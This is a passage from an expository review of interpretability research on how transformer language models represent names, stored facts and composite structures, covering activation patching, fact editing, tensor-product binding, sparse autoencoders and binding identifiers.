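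Feucht and colleagues ruled out one trivial cause of the drop, that the probes had seen too few names in training. A shortage of names would also have hurt the probes at first and middle tokens, and most of the test sequences, both in names and elsewhere, were absent from the training text. The result for single-token names makes it unlikely that the end of a noun phrase is enough to cause the drop. To show that erasure is part of the joining process, researchers would have to prevent the erasure and see whether the name still forms.

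### Neurons that detect compound words

If the early layers recognise "social security" as a unit, some neurons must respond to the combination and not to either word alone. A single neuron can do this. Suppose it adds 1 for each of the two words present, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is. The simplest design would have one such neuron for every compound.

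Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for these neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They trained probes limited to one or a few neurons to distinguish each compound from word pairs containing only one of its words. For every compound, they found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

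When the researchers ran the same neurons on a much larger body of text, each fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model fired on "factors" after "prime" and on part of "International Coven", so its activation can't show which of them is present.

Several neurons together can distinguish a compound from other word sequences. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security", though each also responded to its own set of other sequences. Some of those sequences activated a neuron more strongly than "social security" did, but they rarely activated all three. The sum of the three activations separated the compound almost perfectly from every other sequence the researchers observed.

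This arrangement saves a great deal of space, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and the largest of the models has about 524,000 neurons. Pairs are well suited to superposition because only one can end at any given position, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that neurons that detect pairs in this way should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, since each must ignore many partial matches. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

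The weights are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it. The three-neuron result shows that the sum identifies the compound, but it doesn't show that later layers compute this sum. Even so, the result is a reason to expect the network to represent an object across many neurons. A search for the "social security neuron" would find dozens of candidates, and each would also respond to other things.

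### Enrichment at the last token

Researchers became interested in the last token of a name while trying to find where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of activation patching for GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from producing "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation vector to its saved value.

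Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the vector at the name's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored vectors in the lowest layers while holding the MLPs at the last token in their corrupted state, and the restored vectors lost their effect. Vectors restored in higher layers kept most of their effect, so the lower-layer vectors must depend on the MLPs in between. They proposed that each of these MLPs takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds stored properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

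Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the vector at the last token of a subject's name contains. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. Leaving out common words and word fragments, they measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they called the attributes rate. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words came from the layers.

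To find out which components added the attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last token. Removing early MLPs lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate measures association more than knowledge. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rate's rise across layers. Geva and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens works better.

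### Extracting one attribute

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model needs one fact about Beats Music at the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the subject, in a window of several layers at a time. In the middle to upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation, "is owned by", before it attends to the subject.

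They then applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer at the last position. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer. For MLP outputs, the figure was only 31.3%. In the subject's vector, at the point where attention read from it, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were evidently doing more than passing on whatever was most prominent there.

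Some of the knowledge may be in the attention heads. A head's weights mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. So the vector doesn't have to contain every fact explicitly, provided it identifies the thing well enough for a head to supply the rest.

When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from earlier in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half. They concluded that extraction depends on enrichment. But in the earliest layers the vector also doesn't identify the name, so the experiment can't show whether the rate fell because the vector lacked facts about the subject or because it didn't identify the subject.

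*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the model reaches an answer through several mechanisms at once. For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", each mechanism contributes independently, and the contributions add up to favour the correct answer.

### The attempt to take the lookup apart

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain enrichment neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sport of about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLPs. The first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position, and MLPs 2 to 6 convert the sum of the two into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. This reduced version gave the right sport for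 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

A linear function can't do this job. If f were linear, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

and a score that was high for the two real basketball players would also have to be high for at least one of the invented names. The MLPs must respond to the combination of first name and surname, as the compound neurons do.

The team first tested whether many neurons each detect a combination of names independently and then add all the facts about that person at once. Three results contradicted this idea:

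- Blocking the paths between the five MLPs damaged performance, especially the paths from the first, so the MLPs build on each other's output.
- The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact mostly didn't matter for the others. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, possibly because both are years.
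- Many neurons that affected the answer responded more strongly to a full name than the responses to its two halves would predict. Typically, only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLPs had detected the combination.

The researchers next considered whether early MLPs scramble each pair of names into a vector unrelated to any other, as a hash function does, and later MLPs look up the facts for that vector. Consistent with this, the outputs of the MLPs were 60–70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the names. But pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport in the early layers, and probes could read the sport there, with accuracy that rose gradually across the layers. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for invented combinations, which a scrambler with no stored knowledge would not do. The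 researchers thought a weaker version of the hypothesis might be true and could not find a way to refute it.

One neuron did have a recognisable role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron fired on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The team considered the project mostly a failure, though an informative one. Knowing which sport Tim Duncan plays is almost no help in predicting which sport George Brett plays, so there may be no general procedure to find, only a large table spread over many neurons. Names are a useful extreme case in the dispute over whether MLPs retrieve words or compute them. No rule leads from "Tim" and "Duncan" to basketball, so the model has to retrieve the fact, but it does this in several dependent steps rather than by matching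 one stored key.

### Tests on newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these experiments on 17 models. They present four in detail, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested each of these on 100 facts that it completes correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the outputs of early MLPs at the subject's last token had a large effect, as in the older work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect than restoring early MLP outputs. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained Qwen model, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

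Choe and colleagues got a conflicting result in another test. When they held the early attention outputs of the Qwen models in their corrupted state, the effect of restoring other activations hardly fell. They concluded that this method fails to suppress attention properly. When they instead zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers, early attention again mattered more than the MLPs. From this they infer that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers.

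A simpler possible explanation for the same result is that early attention combines the tokens of the name. The noise corrupts all of these tokens, and restoring an early attention output at the last token brings back clean information about the tokens before it. The effect may therefore come from combining the tokens, which the model needs to do before it can look up any facts, rather than from facts stored in attention. Qwen could rely more heavily on attention for this step and still store most of its facts in MLPs.

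*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for MLP neurons in a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, that respond consistently to a particular entity. The researchers recorded neurons at the last token of the entity's name across many prompts about it. For a substantial subset of entities, they found such neurons in early layers. Suppressing an entity's neurons impaired the model's recall of facts about that entity in particular.

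This seems to contradict *Fact Finding*, which found no neurons that served all the facts about Michael Jordan. The two studies used different models. The 2026 study also searched specifically for entities with stable neurons, so it doesn't show that most names have one. A neuron can also start the lookup without storing the facts. If later MLPs use its output to find the facts, removing that neuron will affect recall of every fact, even though different neurons supply each one.

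*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) supports the view that facts are distributed across layers. The study used patching to trace which layers a model needs to compute an attribute. It found several necessary steps, often with unused layers in between, and more than one path that could produce the same fact. The paper calls the view that specific MLP layers hold the facts "simplistic and misleading". But it could not establish that a model uses the alternative paths without intervention, and some may be left over from training.

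*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs MLPs that store given facts. Such a construction can show how an MLP could hold a table of facts, but a trained model may do it differently.

### Moving and replacing the vector

If the vector at the last token represents one thing, later attention heads should be able to extract different attributes from it, as they do in Geva and colleagues' account. The vector should still identify that thing when researchers move it elsewhere, and replacing it should change the model's later output about the subject.

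*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model can still write out a name when such a vector is moved to its input. The study took the last token's vector from a middle layer, inserted it at the input and added a learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The model reproduced the exact name in up to 64% of cases, compared with 51% when given the average embedding of all the name's tokens and 33% when given the embedding of the last token alone. The middle-layer vector therefore contains more than the average of the token embeddings, though that average already accounts for much of the success.

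The method worked better for frequent names than for rare ones. The researchers conclude that the last token does not in general encode all the tokens of a name. But when the method succeeds, the spelling must be recoverable from the vector. This fits the idea that erasure changes the form of the token information instead of destroying it, although linear probes and name generation are very different tests.

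A moved vector also carries some of its original context, but only from the text before the name. In "Washington signed the bill", the vector at "Washington" can't reflect the later verb, which shows that Washington is a person and not a city. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) deals with this by giving the model the sentence twice and using the vector at the name in the second copy. In ordinary text, later positions have to resolve the ambiguity, so the vector at a name may represent several candidates at once.

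*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* tested replacement by activating the neurons it had found for an entity. Activating a single neuron was often enough to make Qwen2.5-7B produce facts about that entity. Activating the wrong neuron or using an average over entities worked less well. Later layers evidently use the resulting vector in place of the one the name would have produced.

Meng and colleagues replaced one attribute and left the rest of the object intact. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix W of a single MLP so that the model puts the Space Needle in Paris. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output vector that they optimise until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The edit is:

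W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C measures how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text, and using it limits the edit's effect on other keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the MLP now outputs the new vector whenever it receives the key for the Space Needle. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the new answer appeared 99.8% of the time, though ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%.

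The edit shows that later layers take facts about the Space Needle from this position. It doesn't show that the original fact was stored in the edited MLP, because the researchers optimised v to work wherever they inserted it. Geva and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that edits also succeed in layers where patching finds no sign of the fact.

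## Ways to hold a composite in a single vector

The scores for the next token come from the vector at the last position alone. If the next word depends on who photographed whom, information about both objects and their roles has to reach that vector.

One way to combine vectors is to add them, as features combine in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Addition works well for sets because the sum stays similar to each of its parts, but it loses the order of the parts. In a toy space of four dimensions, let Obama be e₁ = (1,0,0,0) and the tower be e₂ = (0,1,0,0). Their sum is (1,1,0,0) regardless of which one is taking the photograph.

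A model could give every pairing of an object with a role its own feature, such as "Obama as photographer". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that language would need far too many such features, and that a list of them wouldn't show how they are related. The network would have to learn about "Obama as photographer" and "Obama as the person photographed" separately. The alternative is a fixed rule that computes the vector for a pairing from the vector for the object. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey such rules, most of which use either matrices or tensor products. They also cover identifiers that link vectors at different positions, which are discussed in the next section.

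### A matrix for each place

To represent a pair of objects x and y in order, choose two different matrices A and B and compute

r = Ax + By

In the toy space, let A be the identity, which changes nothing, and let B swap e₁ with e₃ and e₂ with e₄. The photographer goes through A and the thing photographed through B:

| Event | Plain sum | Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| Obama photographs the tower | (1,1,0,0) | e₁ + e₄ = (1,0,0,1) |
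| The tower photographs Obama | (1,1,0,0) | e₂ + e₃ = (0,1,1,0) |

A later layer checks whether an object v is the photographer by taking the inner product of r with Av, and whether v is the thing photographed by taking the inner product of r with Bv. With r = (1,0,0,1), Obama scores 1 as photographer and 0 as the thing photographed, while the tower scores 0 as photographer and 1 as the thing photographed.

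The drawback is that every object now needs two directions. Two objects and two places already fill the toy space. If a bridge had the vector e₃, then "Obama as the thing photographed" and "the bridge as photographer" would be the same vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random orthogonal matrices mostly avoid this. If m object vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the 2m vectors Av and Bv will probably be too.

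Reading an object back still involves some error, because random directions are only nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With sixteen bound objects in the sum, an absent object will typically score about 0.06 above or below 0. An object that is present scores about 1, which is far higher, but the largest errors among many thousands of candidates will be several times 0.06. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore expect long lists to limit how many features a network can use.

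Attention does something similar, because each head applies its own matrix to what it copies. With several heads, the stream becomes

r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … + Aₖyₖ

and each matrix defines a slot that later layers can read separately. The slots don't need separate sets of dimensions, because they can be in superposition just as features can. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact. Transformers have non-linear steps in between, and nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads send an object in clearly different directions. A head's matrix also has low rank, so it passes on only part of what it reads, and later layers can recover only the features that survive.

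### Trees

The same idea extends to composites inside composites. For a parent with two children, fix two matrices and compute

parent = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂

where either child can itself be a parent. If Michelle knows that Obama photographed the tower, the vector is

r = M₁·Michelle + M₂(M₁·Obama + M₂·tower) = M₁·Michelle + M₂M₁·Obama + M₂M₂·tower

The matrices in front of each object encode the path to it from the top of the tree. A later layer finds who took the photograph by comparing r with M₂M₁v for each candidate v.

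This only works if different paths give different products. The matrices from the toy example work for a pair but fail here. A is the identity and applying B twice undoes the swap, so Michelle and the tower are both left unchanged. The same vector would also describe a tower that knows that Obama photographed Michelle. Random matrices avoid the problem because M₁M₂ almost always differs from M₂M₁. But the number of directions doubles with every level, so a tree with three levels of branching needs eight for each object.

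Wattenberg and Viégas had not found this exact scheme in earlier work. They describe it as a linear version of the Tree-RNN, an older kind of network that computes a sentence's vector by combining the vectors of its phrases. A transformer could build small trees of fixed depth this way, because attention heads can read from grammatically related words. They suggest searching trained networks for the scheme, but present no evidence that any transformer uses it.

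### Multiplying objects by roles

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed representing the places by vectors as well. He called the places roles and the things in them fillers. Each filler f is combined with its role r in an outer product f rᵀ, a table in which the entry in row a and column b is the product of f's entry a and r's entry b. The composite is the sum of these tables:

E = Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ

To read out the filler of role j, multiply E by an "unbinding" vector uⱼ whose inner product is 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role. All other terms disappear:

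E uⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

For example, let Obama be (1,0) and the tower (0,1), and let the photographer's role be (1,0) and the other role (0,1). When Obama photographs the tower, E has the columns (1,0) and (0,1). In the reverse case, the columns are (0,1) and (1,0). Joining the two columns end to end gives (1,0,0,1) in the first case and (0,1,1,0) in the second, the same vectors that the matrices A and B produced.

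This is no coincidence. To fit E into a vector h of the network's size, Zhang and McCoy write its columns one below the other and apply a matrix W and a constant b:

h = W vec(E) + b

If a role has the entries ρ₁, …, ρₖ, the columns for its filler are ρ₁f, …, ρₖf. Split W into matching blocks W₁, …, Wₖ, and the filler contributes

(ρ₁W₁ + … + ρₖWₖ) f

to h. With the role fixed, everything in the brackets is a single fixed matrix. A tensor product with fixed roles is therefore a case of matrix binding, in which all the matrices come from the same blocks. Roles with similar vectors get similar matrices, so what a network learns about the person who photographs something could partly carry over to the person who films it. The tensor form also allows roles that aren't fixed. The product xyᵀ binds two objects directly, and anyone who knows y can recover x up to its length, because xyᵀy = ‖y‖²x.

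The drawback is size. The outer product of two vectors with 4,096 entries has about 17 million. Much of the research on vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that grew out of Smolensky's work, looks for ways to compress it. One is circular convolution, in which

rₖ = Σⱼ xⱼyₖ₋ⱼ

and the indices wrap around at the ends. The result is no longer than x, but reading an object back gives only a noisy copy, which the system has to match to the nearest known vector. Swapping x and y also makes no difference to the result. The network would have to convolve Obama and the tower each with a role vector and add the two results.

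Another variant uses vectors of zeros and ones. A fixed permutation P rearranges the entries of y, and the two vectors are then combined by ⊕, which gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

r = x ⊕ P(y)

For example, if x = 1010, y = 0110, and P moves every entry one place to the right, with the last going to the front, then P(y) = 0011 and r = x ⊕ P(y) = 1001. Applying ⊕ to r and P(y) gives back x. Swapping x and y would give r = 0011 instead. The method is exact for a single pair, but in practice it needs extremely long vectors.

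Wattenberg and Viégas see no obvious way for ordinary deep networks to do tensor binding, and they cite mixed evidence on whether networks do it. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had largely negative results, while work on recurrent networks found some signs of tensor binding. Binding to fixed roles is easier than this suggests, because the network needs only a matrix for each role, and attention heads already supply matrices.

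### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on vectors from three language models. They generated all 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student" from 77 occupations and five verbs, and took the last-layer vector at the full stop. They fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b on 80% of the sentences. On held-out sentences, the formula explained 71% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. For three models designed to produce sentence vectors, it explained at least 90%.

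These figures reveal less about tensor products than they seem to. The role vectors had four dimensions for three roles, and the filler vectors for the language models had 256 dimensions for 82 words. That is enough for W to assign any vector to each of the 159 word-place pairs, so the fit tests only whether each word contributes a fixed vector for its place and the contributions add up. Even so, the fit misses 26–36%. Because a sentence always produces the same vector, this remainder must depend on particular combinations of words, unless the fitting was imperfect.

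A better test of shared structure is to leave some word-role pairs out of the fitting altogether, so that the formula has to predict, say, "chef" as subject from its use as object. Zhang and McCoy report that in an exploratory version of this test, the fit generalised to the missing pairs. That would not happen if the vectors for "chef" in the two roles were unrelated.

They also used the formula for activation patching. The model had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and they replaced activations to change the answer from one occupation to another. They computed each new activation by changing the subject's term in the formula, rather than taking it from a second run. Across layers and positions, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999 in all three models. This shows that swapping a subject shifts these vectors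 by a predictable amount. But patching mattered mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late ones, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model uses the composite at the full stop.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a more tightly constrained tensor form. They studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. A board position is a composite of 64 squares, each of which is empty or holds a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. Earlier work had found that linear probes can read the whole board from the model's vectors, with one direction for each of the 64 × 3 = 192 pairs of square and content.

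The tensor probe computes a matrix B from the model's vector and scores the content c of square s as rₛᵀB f꜀, where rₛ is a learned vector for the square and f꜀ is a learned vector for the content. When the square vectors had 64 dimensions, the probe only rewrote the 192 separate directions in another form. With 52 dimensions it could not do this, yet it reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same number of parameters with a general-purpose method gave only 85% accuracy.

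Some of the saving is trivial. A probe's three scores for a square matter only relative to each other, so two directions per square are enough. Without the redundant third direction, linear probes would have 65,536 parameters. The tensor probe has 56,582, which is 86% as many.

The square vectors are more persuasive. About 60% of their nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch on the board, though the probe was not given the board's layout. The number of rows and columns separating two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for a probe trained on random codes for the same game positions. The model's vectors evidently contain some structure that links the squares.

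When Lee and colleagues changed a square's content in B and translated the change back into the model's vector, the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require. Edits with plain linear probes worked about as well, so this result isn't evidence for the tensor form in particular. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model computes tensor products or natively stores the board in this form.

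### Separate spaces or one product space

All these formulas add up one term for each place and have no term for combinations. A network could instead track every combination, which is more accurate but takes far more dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out when one term per place is good enough and tested which option transformers learn.

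Imagine three hidden machines, each in one of three states, that all emit a symbol at every step. The model sees a single token that stands for the combination of symbols, and nothing tells it that there are three machines. To predict the next token well, it has to estimate what state they are in. For one machine, that takes three probabilities that sum to one, so they vary in two dimensions. The model has two ways to handle all three machines:

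- A joint representation has a probability for each of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which vary in 26 dimensions.
- A factored representation keeps separate probabilities for each machine, in subspaces at right angles to each other, and needs 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 dimensions.

For machines with d₁, …, d_N states, a joint distribution over all combinations of states takes d₁ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, while the factored form, with a separate distribution for each machine, takes (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). If the machines are independent given the tokens so far, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factored form loses no information.

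Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on data from five such processes, with 432 possible tokens. The joint form would need 242 dimensions and the factored form 10. To account for 95% of the variance in the stream, the joint form should need 135 dimensions and the factored form 10. The trained model used 11. A wider model with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint form, gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly separate, since their dimensions added up to 14 when measured individually and 12 when measured together. This separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before any layer had run.

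The model also learned a factored representation in a second experiment, where the processes were not fully independent. Each process depended on the outputs of those before it, but the tokens still contained everything needed to update each estimate separately.

The researchers then broke this condition by replacing a share ε of the tokens with random ones. The model can't identify which tokens are random. If a token looks unlikely for one process, it is more likely to be noise, which makes it weaker evidence about the other four. This links the estimates, so a factored representation loses information. Even so, the models first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps for every value of ε. They stayed there when there was little noise and slowly expanded when there was more.

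Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. A more modest reading is that the separate estimates account for most of the achievable improvement, so the model learns them first and the links between them later. The 95% threshold could also exclude information about combinations if it accounts for little of the variance. Recurrent networks showed the same pattern only partly, and less clearly as they got wider.

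The savings would be much larger for language. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, a joint representation of subject, verb and object would need 77 × 77 × 5 − 1 = 29,644 dimensions, more than the stream of any of the three models has. A factored representation would need only 76 + 4 + 76 = 156. That is a good reason to expect separate slots for the places in a composite. But the experiments don't show how a network handles an object that can appear in any of those places, because each synthetic process had its own symbols. A model could factor its representations perfectly and still have unrelated vectors for Obama as the photographer and Obama as the person photographed.

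### Duplicate and missing features

Composites are a problem for sparse autoencoders, which approximate every vector as a sum of entries from one dictionary. Suppose the network binds pairs as z = x + Ay, where x and y are each a sum of a few features v from a set of m. Then z is a sum of a few vectors from a set of 2m, namely every v and every Av. An autoencoder trained only on z will probably learn all of them. The dictionary then has two entries for Obama, one for x and one for y, with nothing linking them. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A list of three objects would triple the entries, and a tree would add more.

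Tensor products could be worse, because if the network binds x and y directly and compresses the result, every pair of features can have its own direction, for m² in total. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a dictionary that has one entry for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Many pairs would also be too rare for the autoencoder to find. It might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss the vector for inspiring architecture, and the missing pairs would look like unexplained residue.

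The argument rests on idealised assumptions and is presented as conjectural. One proposed test is to look for a single matrix that turns many dictionary entries into their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echo features.

Zhang and McCoy's results can't distinguish echo features from ordinary ones. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on their sentence vectors and checked the entries against concepts such as "actor as subject". For the three language models, an entry that matched a concept was more active when the concept was present than when it was absent in 94–98% of comparisons. But an entry that responds to "actor" as either subject or object would also score about 99% on "actor as subject", since only one sentence in 77 has an actor as its object.

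Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each position:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v be the direction for toxic content. After this layer, v indicates that the current token is toxic, and Av indicates that the previous token was. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the last token of many prompts, which is usually a harmless function word. The probe learns Av and predicts toxic continuations well. The researcher then subtracts Av from every vector to make the model more polite, but this leaves v in place, and the model may rely mostly on v. An effective edit would subtract some of both v and Av, and only experiments could show how much of each. If subtracting Av fails, there may also be a simpler explanation,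 since probes often pick up correlations the model doesn't use.

### Adding combinations to the dictionary

If sparse autoencoders miss how features combine, one remedy is to model the combinations explicitly. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks store two kinds of information in the same vectors: which features are present, and how they combine. To capture the second kind, he added two terms to a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features. The linear term is another weighted sum of the feature activations fᵢ. The non-linear term is based on products of pairs,

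Σ (vᵢfᵢ)(vⱼfⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where vᵢ is a learned vector for feature i and the multiplication is entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both features are active.

On the middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model, training everything together lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, which Claflin reports as a 41.3% improvement. When he ran the model on the reconstructed vectors, the divergence from its original predictions was 51.6% lower than with the plain autoencoder.

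Almost all of this improvement comes from the linear term, which lowered the divergence by 50.9% by itself. Adding the products raised the reduction to only 51.9%. In an earlier version, trained in two stages, the linear term supplied 95.5% of the correction. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder already computes a weighted sum of features. If the linear term uses the same active features as the autoencoder, the two sums are equivalent to a single sum with different weights, and the improvement would have to come from how the system was trained. The size of the improvement also depends on which autoencoder is used for comparison. The paper reports another plain autoencoder with an error of 0.136, lower than the combined system's, though the settings may have differed.

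The evidence for real combinations comes from one experiment on the non-linear part. Claflin decomposed it with a second autoencoder and chose the feature that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing this feature's activation affected the scores of formal and informal words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027). A control feature had no such effect. This suggests that the non-linear part contains some information about combinations, but the result is modest and comes from one feature in one layer of one model. The text that activated these features most strongly did not help interpret them, because it was mostly words like "that" and punctuation marks.

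Products of this kind also wouldn't show who photographed whom, because the product of the activations for Obama and the tower is the same in either order. It can show that the two occur together, but the features would already have to encode each one's role.

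## Ways to hold a composite across several positions

A transformer can spread a composite across several positions instead of packing it into one vector. Even at the last token of a text, attention can read the vectors at all earlier positions. The network could therefore leave each object at its own position and record only which objects belong together.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways to do this, both familiar from ordinary software. The first is a pointer, which refers to a place. If pⱼ is the vector for position j and A is a fixed matrix, the object at position i can carry

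tᵢ + Apⱼ

and a later attention head can use the second term to find the partner at j. The second is an identifier, a tag that both objects share, like the customer number that links two tables in a database. Two vectors belong together if a fixed matrix that reads only the tag gives nearly the same result for both:

Mtᵢ ≈ Mtⱼ

There is strong evidence that language models use tags in short, artificial texts. In longer texts they combine several methods, and the tags seem to depend largely on the order in which the text mentions things.

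### Binding identifiers

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b short texts about two people and two countries. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the task is to identify the city Bob lives in. The model's weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand.

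According to their hypothesis, the model adds a tag to each of the four vectors as it reads:

| Position | Content | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f(Alice) | + b(0) |
| France | g(France) | + c(0) |
| Bob | f(Bob) | + b(1) |
| Thailand | g(Thailand) | + c(1) |

The tags b(1) and c(1) don't have to be the same vector, as long as later layers treat them as a match. To answer the question, the model finds Bob's tag and retrieves the country whose tag matches it.

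If this is right, the vector at "France" contains nothing about Alice in particular. Feng and Steinhardt replaced that vector at every layer with the vector for the first country in another text about different people. They held the vectors at later positions fixed so that the change could not spread. When asked about Alice, the model gave the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same.

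They then tested whether the model matches people to countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which let the researchers change a vector's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which seemed to come from a general preference for later positions. These results are evidence against the model using a simple pointer to a token position. They don't rule out a tag that records order, because the vectors kept whatever the model had written into them when it first processed the text.

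The most direct test was to swap the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average vector of the first country from the average vector of the second, over 500 samples. The particular countries average out, which leaves c(1) − c(0). They added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", and did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged by the original text:

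| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A score near 0 means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the swap had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed and scored about 0.5. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, so the answer depends on whether the tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

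The tags do not have to be the exact vectors the model normally uses. In LLaMA-13b, the researchers replaced the tags with new ones from the plane that the normal tags span. Accuracy was high when the two new tags were far apart, but fell to about 0.5 when they were close together. This suggests a limit on the number of pairs, because more tags in the same space have to be closer together.

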